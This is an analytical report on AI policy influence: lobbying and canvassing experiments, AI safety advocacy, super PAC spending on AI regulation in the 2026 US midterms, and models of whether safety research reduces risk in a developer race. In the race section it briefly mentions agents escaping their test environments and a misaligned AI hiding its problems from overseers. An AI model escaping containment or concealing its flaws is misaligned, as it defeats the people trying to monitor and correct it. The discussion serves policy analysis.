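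Segerie thinks repetition is essential. Camp and colleagues could also look for its effect, because some legislators took part in both the 2016 and 2017 email experiments. Support was 2.4% among those who had received nothing, 3.2% among those contacted in one year and 1.2% among those contacted in both. But these percentages are based on about nine expressions of support in total, far too few to show whether repetition works.

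In the first experiment, a non-partisan legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators. Support among them was 26.7%, but this overstates the staffer's effect because the staffer had by chance briefed legislators on more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, the gain is four points, with a margin of error of about six in either direction. An earlier experiment by Zelizer with the same staffer found a gain of about five points, so the staffer probably had some influence. Still, the comparison between staffers and lobbyists is less certain than the paper suggests.

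These experiments tested only part of a lobbyist's job. The bills were already written, so nobody could influence their contents. In the 2016 and 2017 email experiments, the comparison group also received a request to tweet, but without the research report. The experiments measured tweets and cosponsorships rather than votes.

Two other experiments suggest that the effect of lobbying depends on who does it and where. In one, calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, a lobbying effort aimed at legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points. It worked when the lobbyists took the staff to dinner, but not when they met them in the capitol building.

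### Persuading voters

Advocates can also try to influence politicians through their voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones to test whether contact such as home visits, phone calls and post changed which candidate people preferred. The average effect in general elections was zero.

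They found two kinds of exception. Contacting people long before the election had some effect, but this faded. Campaigns also had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Working America, the canvassing organisation that ran the nine new experiments, used early tests in one state to choose whom to visit. This gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman, who advised the organisation without pay.

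In a general election, most voters have heard from both sides and know which party they prefer, so the experiments measure the effect of one more contact. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't mean that a party could stop campaigning.

In deep canvassing, a slower method, canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters. In a 2015 trial in Florida, Broockman and Kalla found that conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The conversations also raised support for an anti-discrimination law, even after voters had heard arguments against it. Kalla and Broockman later tested the method on immigration and transgender issues in three larger trials. The effect lasted at least four months but was only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about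 the 53rd. Similar conversations that used arguments without the stories had no effect.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie infers that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, so advocates have to return repeatedly. The comparison with persuading voters about immigration may be too pessimistic. Most voters already have feelings about immigration, while many officials have no settled view on loss of control of AI and also have a professional reason to listen.

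### Giving research to officials

Officials can be receptive to research when nobody is arguing the other side. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more.

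In another, the researchers invited mayors to a session at a national convention on evidence that reminder letters get more taxpayers to pay. Officials left with a printed summary. According to Columbia Business School, when the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later, attending had raised the probability that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

That is a large effect for one meeting, but the policy was unusually easy to adopt. A mayor can send the letters without a vote, and they cost little and bring in money. No industry was spending millions to stop them. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021) warns that local officials may in other cases face many interested parties, each offering selected evidence. A proposal to make AI companies delay a product would face that problem.

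### What have AI safety campaigns achieved?

The evidence on AI campaigns is much weaker, because most of it is campaigners' own counts. ControlAI reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British legislators in about half a year. By December, it had signatures from more than 100 members of the UK's parliaments on a statement asking for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Getting that many politicians to publicly support an unfamiliar concern is an achievement. But the government had not introduced such rules by then, and politicians risk much less by signing a statement than by voting against their own party.

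In Canada, parliamentary hearings followed the signatures that ControlAI had collected. Hearings are closer to a decision than signatures are, since they take up parliamentary time and put evidence on the record, but they don't themselves change the law. Segerie writes that Samuel Buteau, who ran the campaign alone, "triggered" the hearings, but Segerie is an advocate himself, and nobody knows whether parliament would have held similar hearings anyway.

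Segerie's figure of forty members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control comes from a tracker. A slightly different count of 39 members included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, so the subject had not become confined to one party.

Since early 2023, when he says the number was "a handful", it has grown much more slowly than his claimed doubling every five and a half months. If a handful means four, growth to 40 by mid-2026 is a doubling about once a year. At his rate, four members would have become more than 500. Growth may have been faster recently.

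The tracker also doesn't show why members started talking. They heard from advocates, but they also saw AI systems become far more capable. Segerie acknowledges that Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's subsequent White House meeting may have raised political awareness of cyber risks more than all the civil-society groups combined. And a member who mentions AGI may want the US to build it before China does.

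Experiments on AI messages also measure outputs rather than results. The Social Change Lab trial, for example, measured people's willingness to act, but not whether this led to a change in the law.

Campaigners could learn more with little extra effort. If ControlAI wanted to brief 100 legislators over a year, it could choose at random which 50 to see first, then compare the two groups' speeches, questions and votes before briefing the rest. Legislators talk to one another, so the first briefings would also have some effect on the second group, and votes on AI may be too rare to compare. The results would still be more informative than a count of meetings. They would not capture the value of several groups making the same case. Segerie quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, who says such mutual support is one reason policy successes are hard to attribute.

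Until someone runs such a test, evidence from other fields suggests that one more advocate will usually have a small effect on a prominent fight and a larger one on a question few people are working on. The Brazilian letters are the clearest example. Kalla and Broockman also found campaigns more persuasive in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. But low attention alone doesn't make success likely. In the study of 98 Washington issues, policy changed on only 9 of the 29 that attracted the least attention, and the researchers found no significant link between attention and change. Segerie recommends replying to open government consultations because so few replies mention catastrophic risk. Replying takes little effort, though he gives no example of a reply that changed a rule.

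## What happened when both sides spent money on AI politics in 2025 and 2026?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which supporters and opponents of AI regulation both had large campaign funds. Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation, and Public First, a rival network, each spent more than $50 million, according to the highest available figures. Their fight grew out of a dispute about state laws.

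### From state laws to super PACs

In 2024, the Californian state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version in a letter to the governor, Gavin Newsom. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it was too broad and would stifle innovation. Anthropic later endorsed other Californian bills. In December 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents.

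Companies that disliked such state laws wanted Congress to override them. Their allies tried and failed twice in 2025 because members of both parties objected, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. One attempt was the tax-bill clause that Senator Ted Cruz championed and the Senate removed that summer. President Trump's December executive order against state AI laws couldn't repeal them, so the industry still wanted a federal law. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for one. The framework urged Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to the Texas Tribune. In October, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future was still running advertisements for a national standard.

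Leading the Future's backers launched it in August 2025, soon after the Senate removed the clause. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the backers were responding to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He doubted that any of this would necessarily have happened without that support.

The backers also had a successful model to copy in Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund, punished candidates who favoured rules it opposed and rewarded allies in both parties. AI investors could have tried the same thing even if Anthropic had stayed out of politics, especially after they lost in the Senate.

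### Who pays for each side?

Leading the Future funds one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces $25 million of Leading the Future's funding to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in OpenAI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives the same total of $125 million. But Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) attributes only $50 million to Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, so the total is uncertain. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

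Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First in November 2025 as a counterweight. Its main body, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. It wants AI companies to be more open about their most advanced models and opposes pre-emption unless Congress passes adequate safeguards of its own.

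Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) specified that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. Press reports sometimes missed this restriction. Bloomberg Government headlined its report on the February gift *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

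The condition may matter less than it appears to. If Public First Action would have spent $40 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gifts let it spend $40 million from other donors on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC.

Anthropic is an AI developer with its own commercial interests. It and its rival OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. When it made its first gift, Anthropic (2026) argued that the rules it wanted would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should spare smaller developers. That is a fair point, but complying would cost less for a company that already tests its models and publishes the results than for a rival that doesn't. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

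Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI companies and executives who had together given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, regards all of these donations as an industry buying influence. Its view is a good reason not to assume that one of the two well-funded networks represented the public interest, although they did want different laws.

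Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026, is less dependent on an AI company. Its backers include union members, AI safety researchers, and current and former OpenAI employees, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The group was far smaller, with nearly $400,000 in hand at the end of June.

### New York's 12th district

The two networks clashed most directly in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so safely Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress. Leading the Future made one of the candidates, Alex Bores, its first major target. Bores was a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and one early advertisement argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation.

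Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Some reports put spending for Bores at nearly $19 million because they include other groups. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports $3.3 million from a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen launched, and Jenkins reports $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance. Adding these to Public First's $15 million gives about $18.6 million. Sledge's total for the two main networks, $21.3 million, is a little lower than the others. It implies about $13 million from Public First, the amount Jenkins gives for Jobs and Democracy alone.

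Bores came second. The winner was Micah Lasher, another state legislator, with 39% of the vote.

AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, but the result doesn't show that the money was useless. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win anyway. Lasher also had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor he once worked for. If Bloomberg's money is added to Leading the Future's, outside spending was about $18 million against Bores and about $19 million for him. The candidates' own campaign funds would change this comparison, but it is probably closer to the real balance than 15 to 8.

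Lasher's status as favourite doesn't show whether the advertisements helped or hurt Bores. Bores could have started far behind and narrowed the gap because the fight made him better known, or he could have started closer and lost ground. Only a series of comparable polls from before and during the advertising could show which happened, and Bloomberg's money would still complicate the answer. According to WYSU's report, the advertising mainly raised Bores' profile in a crowded field.

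Leading the Future didn't gain a friendlier member of Congress, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda as his opponent. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either. Public First had spent $15 million on a choice between two supporters of the Act. That is almost 50 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in all of 2025, and the value of one seat makes it hard to justify.

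Both networks probably cared more about the message to other politicians. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to expect support. Molly White, a writer who tracks the technology industry's political spending, also doubted that one junior member would have much effect on AI law, and expected the winner to use the victory as a threat.

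A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill now knows that the industry may spend $8 million to defeat her, that others may spend twice as much to support her, and that she may still lose. Bores was more hopeful, saying the industry had tried to frighten people and had instead learned how ready they were to push back.

### OpenAI's staff and the withdrawn $25 million

The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million and paid half of it. By February, some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the size of the Brockmans' political gifts, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which relays a *WIRED* report.

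After the Bores race, OpenAI staff objected much more strongly to Brockman's support for the super PAC. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) describes internal messages, obtained by the news site *Semafor*, in which engineers and researchers warned managers that his support was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented staff to Anthropic. In September, news broke that the Brockmans had backed out of giving the remaining $25 million. Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

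The lost donation was about three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. But the attack on Bores may not have been the only reason for the loss. The Brockmans had also given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, and some users had started a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions in protest. OpenAI's executives were stepping up their calls for federal safety rules, which made it awkward for the company's president to fund a group that opposed restrictive rules.

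In mid-October another donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the super PAC and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. He was the only Democratic funder the super PAC had named. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Contest models usually leave out this kind of response because they treat each side as a single player with a single aim. OpenAI needs researchers whom Anthropic would gladly hire, and many of them evidently care about AI regulation. These researchers could make Brockman's donations damaging to OpenAI without spending any money. This pressure probably wouldn't work on an investor such as Andreessen Horowitz, which doesn't depend on the same employees.

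### The November results

NDTV Profit published these totals after the election, when two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | over $63M (its own figure) | at least $54M |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Both networks claimed success. Public First had helped to elect Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future had backed many more winners, but it lost its largest bet in a competitive general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on the losing candidate, the Republican senator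 Darline Graham.

### Why win rates don't measure influence

Leading the Future's higher win rate mostly reflects which candidates it chose. It spent most of its general-election money in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without help, and the other eight had an even chance, they could expect to win 42 seats without the money, one more than they actually won. If the money had raised every candidate's chance by five percentage points, it would have added two or three winners, too few to distinguish from luck.

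The national swing to the Democrats also affected both rates. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but Democrats were winning across the country that night. The issue of AI may still have hurt her, since her opponent attacked her as "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quotes strategists from both parties who thought that voters' anger about data centres had hurt Republicans.

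Many of the advertisements also had no visible connection with AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. One affiliate funded by Leading the Future praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Voters persuaded by these advertisements were choosing a party loyalist, and may not have known that an AI company's views were involved.

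Money is more likely to have changed the result in some primaries, where Kalla and Broockman also found campaigns more persuasive. In Texas, American Mission paid for nearly half the advertising for Chris Gober, the "MAGA warrior", who won the nomination for an open seat. The strongest example of Public First's money changing a result may be Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly held off a progressive challenger in March with more than $1.6 million of its help. The close result makes it plausible that this money decided the race, but doesn't prove it. In Montana, a Leading the Future affiliate spent $877,000 supporting the opponent of a Republican who said that he "got crushed". He lost by 30 points, so he would probably have lost without that spending.

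Even a candidate who won because of a network's money might not vote the way the network wanted. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat, was among Leading the Future's top beneficiaries and called for "federal guardrails" on AI. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect. Public First also ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to pre-emption, and he came out in favour of state AI rules. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the networks mostly supported candidates who already agreed with them, an approach that changes few minds.

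Leading the Future may not need many votes if its main aim is to block bills. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But a federal law overriding state rules, known as pre-emption, would normally need 60 votes too. The requirement therefore helps Leading the Future block new federal rules and helps Public First block pre-emption, although states can keep passing AI laws while Congress is deadlocked.

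### Adding up the money

Published totals for the same election differ by a factor of two because they cover different things:

| Total | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | $117M | The two networks' overall spending, using Public First's own figure |
| Stan, citing White's tracker | $79M | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| Sledge | $59M | The two networks' congressional races up to late October |

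Super PACs have to report what they spend for or against federal candidates, while non-profits can buy issue advertising and disclose much less. Election filings that Koltai examined just before the vote show that Public First's two party-specific super PACs had received about $28 million from the rest of the network. Unless other donors gave the super PACs a great deal directly, or much more money arrived in the last days, more than half of Public First's $63 million must have gone elsewhere. The most likely use is advertisements about AI policy, since Anthropic's $40 million could not be spent on election campaigning.

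Leading the Future's spending is easy to count twice. Its main committee had paid out about $52 million by the start of November, but $40 million of that went to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission, which then spent it on campaigns. The final recipients are often unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the two affiliates paid almost $39 million to newly created Delaware companies for advertising, consulting and other services. Campaign Legal Center has complained to the Federal Election Commission that this hides the real suppliers. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the Commission doesn't have enough members in office to rule on the complaint.

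According to filings, the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and $8.5 million into general elections by 26 October. Sledge calculated that contested general elections had received 5% of their direct spending. Late spending on Graham probably raised the final share a little, but the $4.8 million spent on her was only about 6% of the $79 million total.

Observers whom Sledge interviewed thought the networks had pulled back because AI had become so unpopular. That is plausible for Leading the Future, which had spent only $7.4 million on general elections although it reported that its network still had $34 million. But the networks also had ordinary reasons to prefer primaries. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and an AI group usually cares more about which candidate a party nominates than about which party wins.

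Both networks spent much less than some other donors. Fairshake spent $166 million on the election and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Meta was prepared to spend $65 million supporting candidates for state office, so counting only congressional races leaves out much of the industry's money.

### Did spending provoke more spending?

There is fairly strong evidence that industry money mobilised the safety side. The founders of Public First and Guardrails Alliance set up both groups to counter Leading the Future. At the end of June, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, exceeding its original goal of $50 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million came in the previous ten days, a period that included the Bores primary. The group's organisers credited a backlash against the industry's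 super PACs.

Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against one state legislator probably brought its opponents more money than it cost. However, fundraisers like to say that anger at an opponent is bringing in money, and some large donors may have decided to give earlier. Public concern about AI was also growing for other reasons, including data centres and a series of security incidents, but a gradual change in opinion alone would not easily explain $20 million in ten days.

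There is less evidence that Leading the Future was responding to the other side. Kovacevich may be right that Anthropic's support for state laws led investors to create Leading the Future, but he is one observer, and those investors had obvious financial reasons to want lighter rules. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million before Public First existed, so Public First can't explain the size of its original fund. After Public First outspent it in New York, Leading the Future didn't respond with an even larger campaign in the autumn. Public First didn't escalate either, and had spent only $1.1 million on general elections by 26 October.

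The two sides escalated their spending against each other in one primary, and then both largely withdrew. Contest models allow for this pattern, but the change in public opinion could also have produced it.

It is unclear from these events whether Leading the Future made a mistake by attacking Bores. The attack gave the group's opponents a cause and probably contributed to the loss of a $25 million donation. But it may also have frightened other legislators, and if any of them quietly decided not to sponsor an AI bill, there would be no record of it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argues that members of Congress will now be more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and may be too optimistic, but many Democrats did win in 2026 after campaigning against the technology industry.

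The results also can't show what would have happened if the safety side had spent nothing. Leading the Future might have defeated more candidates like Foushee, or used its victories to discourage state laws. Public First's money could have been valuable for preventing this even if no one can identify a result it changed.

Public First's aims for 2027 include federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own rules, according to its post-election memo, as reported in iXBT's *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). For 2028, the group wants AI to be a central issue in elections from the presidency down to state legislatures. It called Leading the Future's results a serious failure but expected the industry's campaign to continue. Estimates of Leading the Future's remaining funds range from just over $20 million to $30 million.

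Other groups are taking up AI regulation on behalf of one party. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation that spent $6.5 million on pro-regulation candidates in the midterms, is starting a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that many Democrats see AI as a strong contrast with Trump. This could bring the safety side more money and attention, but it could also make a federal law harder to pass. In July, Public First had announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress because it expected to need allies in both parties. It almost certainly still needs them, because a federal law would require 60 votes in the Senate.

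## Does technical safety research still help when AI developers respond to it?

The benefit of technical safety research depends on how AI developers respond to it, even though no super PAC campaigns against better ways of testing AI models. If developers ignore a new method, the research achieves little. If they adopt it but respond to the added safety by building more dangerous systems, they lose some or all of the benefit.

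### The argument that research could raise the risk

A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that such research could even make a catastrophe more likely. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than developers with less capable AI.
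2. Cautious developers progress more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers adopt more outside safety measures than reckless ones do.

Suppose researchers show that AI models need an extra set of tests. The tests are voluntary, so only cautious companies run them, and those companies fall slightly behind. Investors then prefer the leaders, who also have better AI to help them build the next model. The gap widens until the cautious companies have little influence on the field.

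If safety research were weak, the cautious companies would run only their own, cheaper checks. They might then stay close enough to the leader to overtake it with a lucky breakthrough. The best outcome needs both strong research and strong policy work, so that governments require the tests and fine companies that avoid them. Despite its stronger title, the post recommends more spending on lobbying, advocacy and policy, preferably without cutting research.

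This example uses invented numbers to show when the argument works. Suppose only the leading developer can cause a catastrophe, and a reckless leader has a 20% chance of causing one. Suppose also that new tests halve the cautious developer's risk but reduce its chance of leading from 50% to 40%.

| | Cautious developer's risk if it leads | Its chance of leading | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious, before the tests | 2% | 50% | 11% |
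| Very cautious, after the tests | 1% | 40% | 12.4% |
| Somewhat cautious, before the tests | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Somewhat cautious, after the tests | 5% | 40% | 14% |

The tests do harm if the cautious developer was already very safe, because they can remove little of its risk, and the overall risk rises a lot if it falls behind. They help if it was only somewhat safer than the reckless developer. Even a very safe developer's tests would reduce the overall risk if the reckless developer adopted enough of them to cut its own risk from 20% to 17%.

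### Do cautious developers fall behind?

Leading developers may well pull ahead once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. But the forum post accepts that the top developers have similar capabilities today, despite their different attitudes to safety. It says that we should have strong evidence before expecting this to last, but predicting a widening gap requires just as much evidence. If a cautious developer were in front, a growing lead would be good news.

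The author thinks the claim that caution slows a developer down is perhaps the weakest of the four. Tests use computing power, and a model that fails them may need retraining. A cautious company may also turn down profitable work. The post's example is Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department, so federal contractors could not use its products.

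On the other hand, accidents also delay developers. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped their test environments in 2026. The author replies that a misaligned AI might hide its problems until it is too late for such a pause. Investors and business customers might also prefer safer companies. The author doubts that investors care much, since they rarely fund safety work or push for regulation, and notes that customers mostly want protection from problems like data leaks. This reply is fair, because a company can protect its customers' data very well and still lose control of its AI.

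Caution might also be only a small disadvantage if the tests needed little computing power. The post's main scenario is about research that shows a need for more safeguards. Research that reduces the resources existing safeguards need would have the opposite effect on the race, because cautious companies could then keep up more easily.

The post assumes that reckless developers are more dangerous, which is true almost by definition, and that the danger comes mainly from whoever leads. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the second assumption some support with a model of rival states. In the model, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. If companies that are behind can also cause a catastrophe, it matters less who leads, and making a cautious company safer is still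 valuable after it falls behind.

### What have developers adopted?

Developers' records only partly fit the idea that cautious companies adopt safety measures and reckless ones don't. Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's ratings of risk management, but other companies were doing useful things that it wasn't. Its score was only 35%, which also suggests that the most cautious company is closer to "somewhat cautious" in the illustration, where extra tests help. But the ratings cover risk management, and a company could score badly on that and still use good technical methods.

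In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling increasingly dangerous models. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and made pausing depend on having a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company known for caution evidently thought that pausing while others continued would do it too much harm, which supports the post's claim about speed. But it also suggests that cautious companies may drop a measure that puts them at a disadvantage before they fall far behind. The research behind that measure would then be wasted, but it wouldn't have given a reckless competitor the lead.

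*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race. This is weak evidence about real companies, because the race was short and simplified, and the finding came from unplanned analyses.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. If all six keep their promises, adoption will be more even than the forum post expects. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

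### When safety leads to more risk-taking

Suppose a developer releases ten AI systems, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10%. A new method then halves the risk of each release. If the developer responds by releasing 20 systems, the chance of an accident is still about 10%. It would be about 7% with 15 releases and about 14% with 30.

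Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after a 1975 study which argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other activities found little or no such effect, but the evidence is strong for NASCAR, the American motor-racing series. *Notes on risk compensation*, an EA Forum post, suggests this is because a racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, while airline passengers gain very little from a recklessly flown plane.

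The post models a single AI developer that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Let *C* be the system's capability, measured by its value to the developer, and let *S* be the amount of safety work that others have already done. Let *k* be how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The developer then maximises:

(*C* + *k*) × *e*^(−*C*/*S*)

The first part is what the developer gains if all goes well, and the second is the probability that it does. One more unit of capability raises the first part by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the second by a proportion of 1/*S*. These are equal when *C* = *S* − *k*, so more safety work leads the developer to deploy a more capable system. In practice there is also a limit to how much capability is useful or possible. With *k* = 1 and a limit of 5, the results are:

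| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% |
| 12 | 5 | 66% |
| 50 | 5 | 90% |

At first, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads the developer to deploy something it would otherwise have held back. Once the developer has reached the limit, further safety work can only help. The same probably happened with aeroplanes. If planes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anybody would have flown and there would have been fewer crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines couldn't offset them by flying more recklessly.

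Risk compensation therefore happens only if a developer is holding back because of the danger. A reader of the post replied that AI developers currently show little such restraint, so safety work now helps in the usual way. The author agreed this was probably true, but thought there was a good chance it would change as AI became more dangerous. Anthropic's new policy fits the reader's view, since it makes restraint depend on having a lead.

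### Safety research in a race

Competition can increase risk compensation, because a company that accepts more danger may also take its rivals' market. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and others in which a safety breakthrough reaches every company. Companies can then build equally capable systems more safely, but each has a reason to build something more capable and riskier. In some cases the added risk cancels the whole safety benefit. Total risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation thinks are very unlikely to hold in practice.

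In this model, small safety improvements help most when companies don't care about safety, because those companies are already building the most capable systems they can and so won't respond by building more capable ones. But according to the forum post on P(doom), these companies won't adopt the improvements. Research that is cheap enough for them to use avoids both problems.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when somebody helps one competitor. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, as in the lottery version of Tullock's contest. A disaster imposes a cost on every developer and cancels the winner's prize. For each developer:

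performance = *B* × (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing power spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

"Safety" here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β measure how quickly performance and safety rise with spending. θ is the strength of the trade-off between performance and safety. When θ is above zero, more capable systems are harder to make safe.

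If α and β are both 0.5, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending improves its odds of avoiding disaster by 19% when the trade-off is mild (θ = 0.5), but worsens them by 16% when it is severe (θ = 1.5). Making computing power cheaper for everybody therefore reduces the danger only if the trade-off is mild.

Jensen and colleagues then give one developer a discount on computing power. Giving it to the more safety-conscious developer is reliably the better choice only when its rival greatly underestimates how hard safety is and nobody but the winner can cause a disaster. If the developer is just somewhat more safety-conscious, the discount often makes things worse, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the cautious developer can't fully make up for this.

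If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be for them, it is often better to help the less worried one. That developer then feels less pressure to compete and can spend more on safety, while the more worried one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. A large enough discount for either developer makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the developer with the discount can concentrate on safety.

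Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, which does not prove that they always hold. The model also assumes that a developer can use the help to improve performance. A safety group that lends engineers to a company gives similar help only if the company moves its own staff onto making its products more capable.

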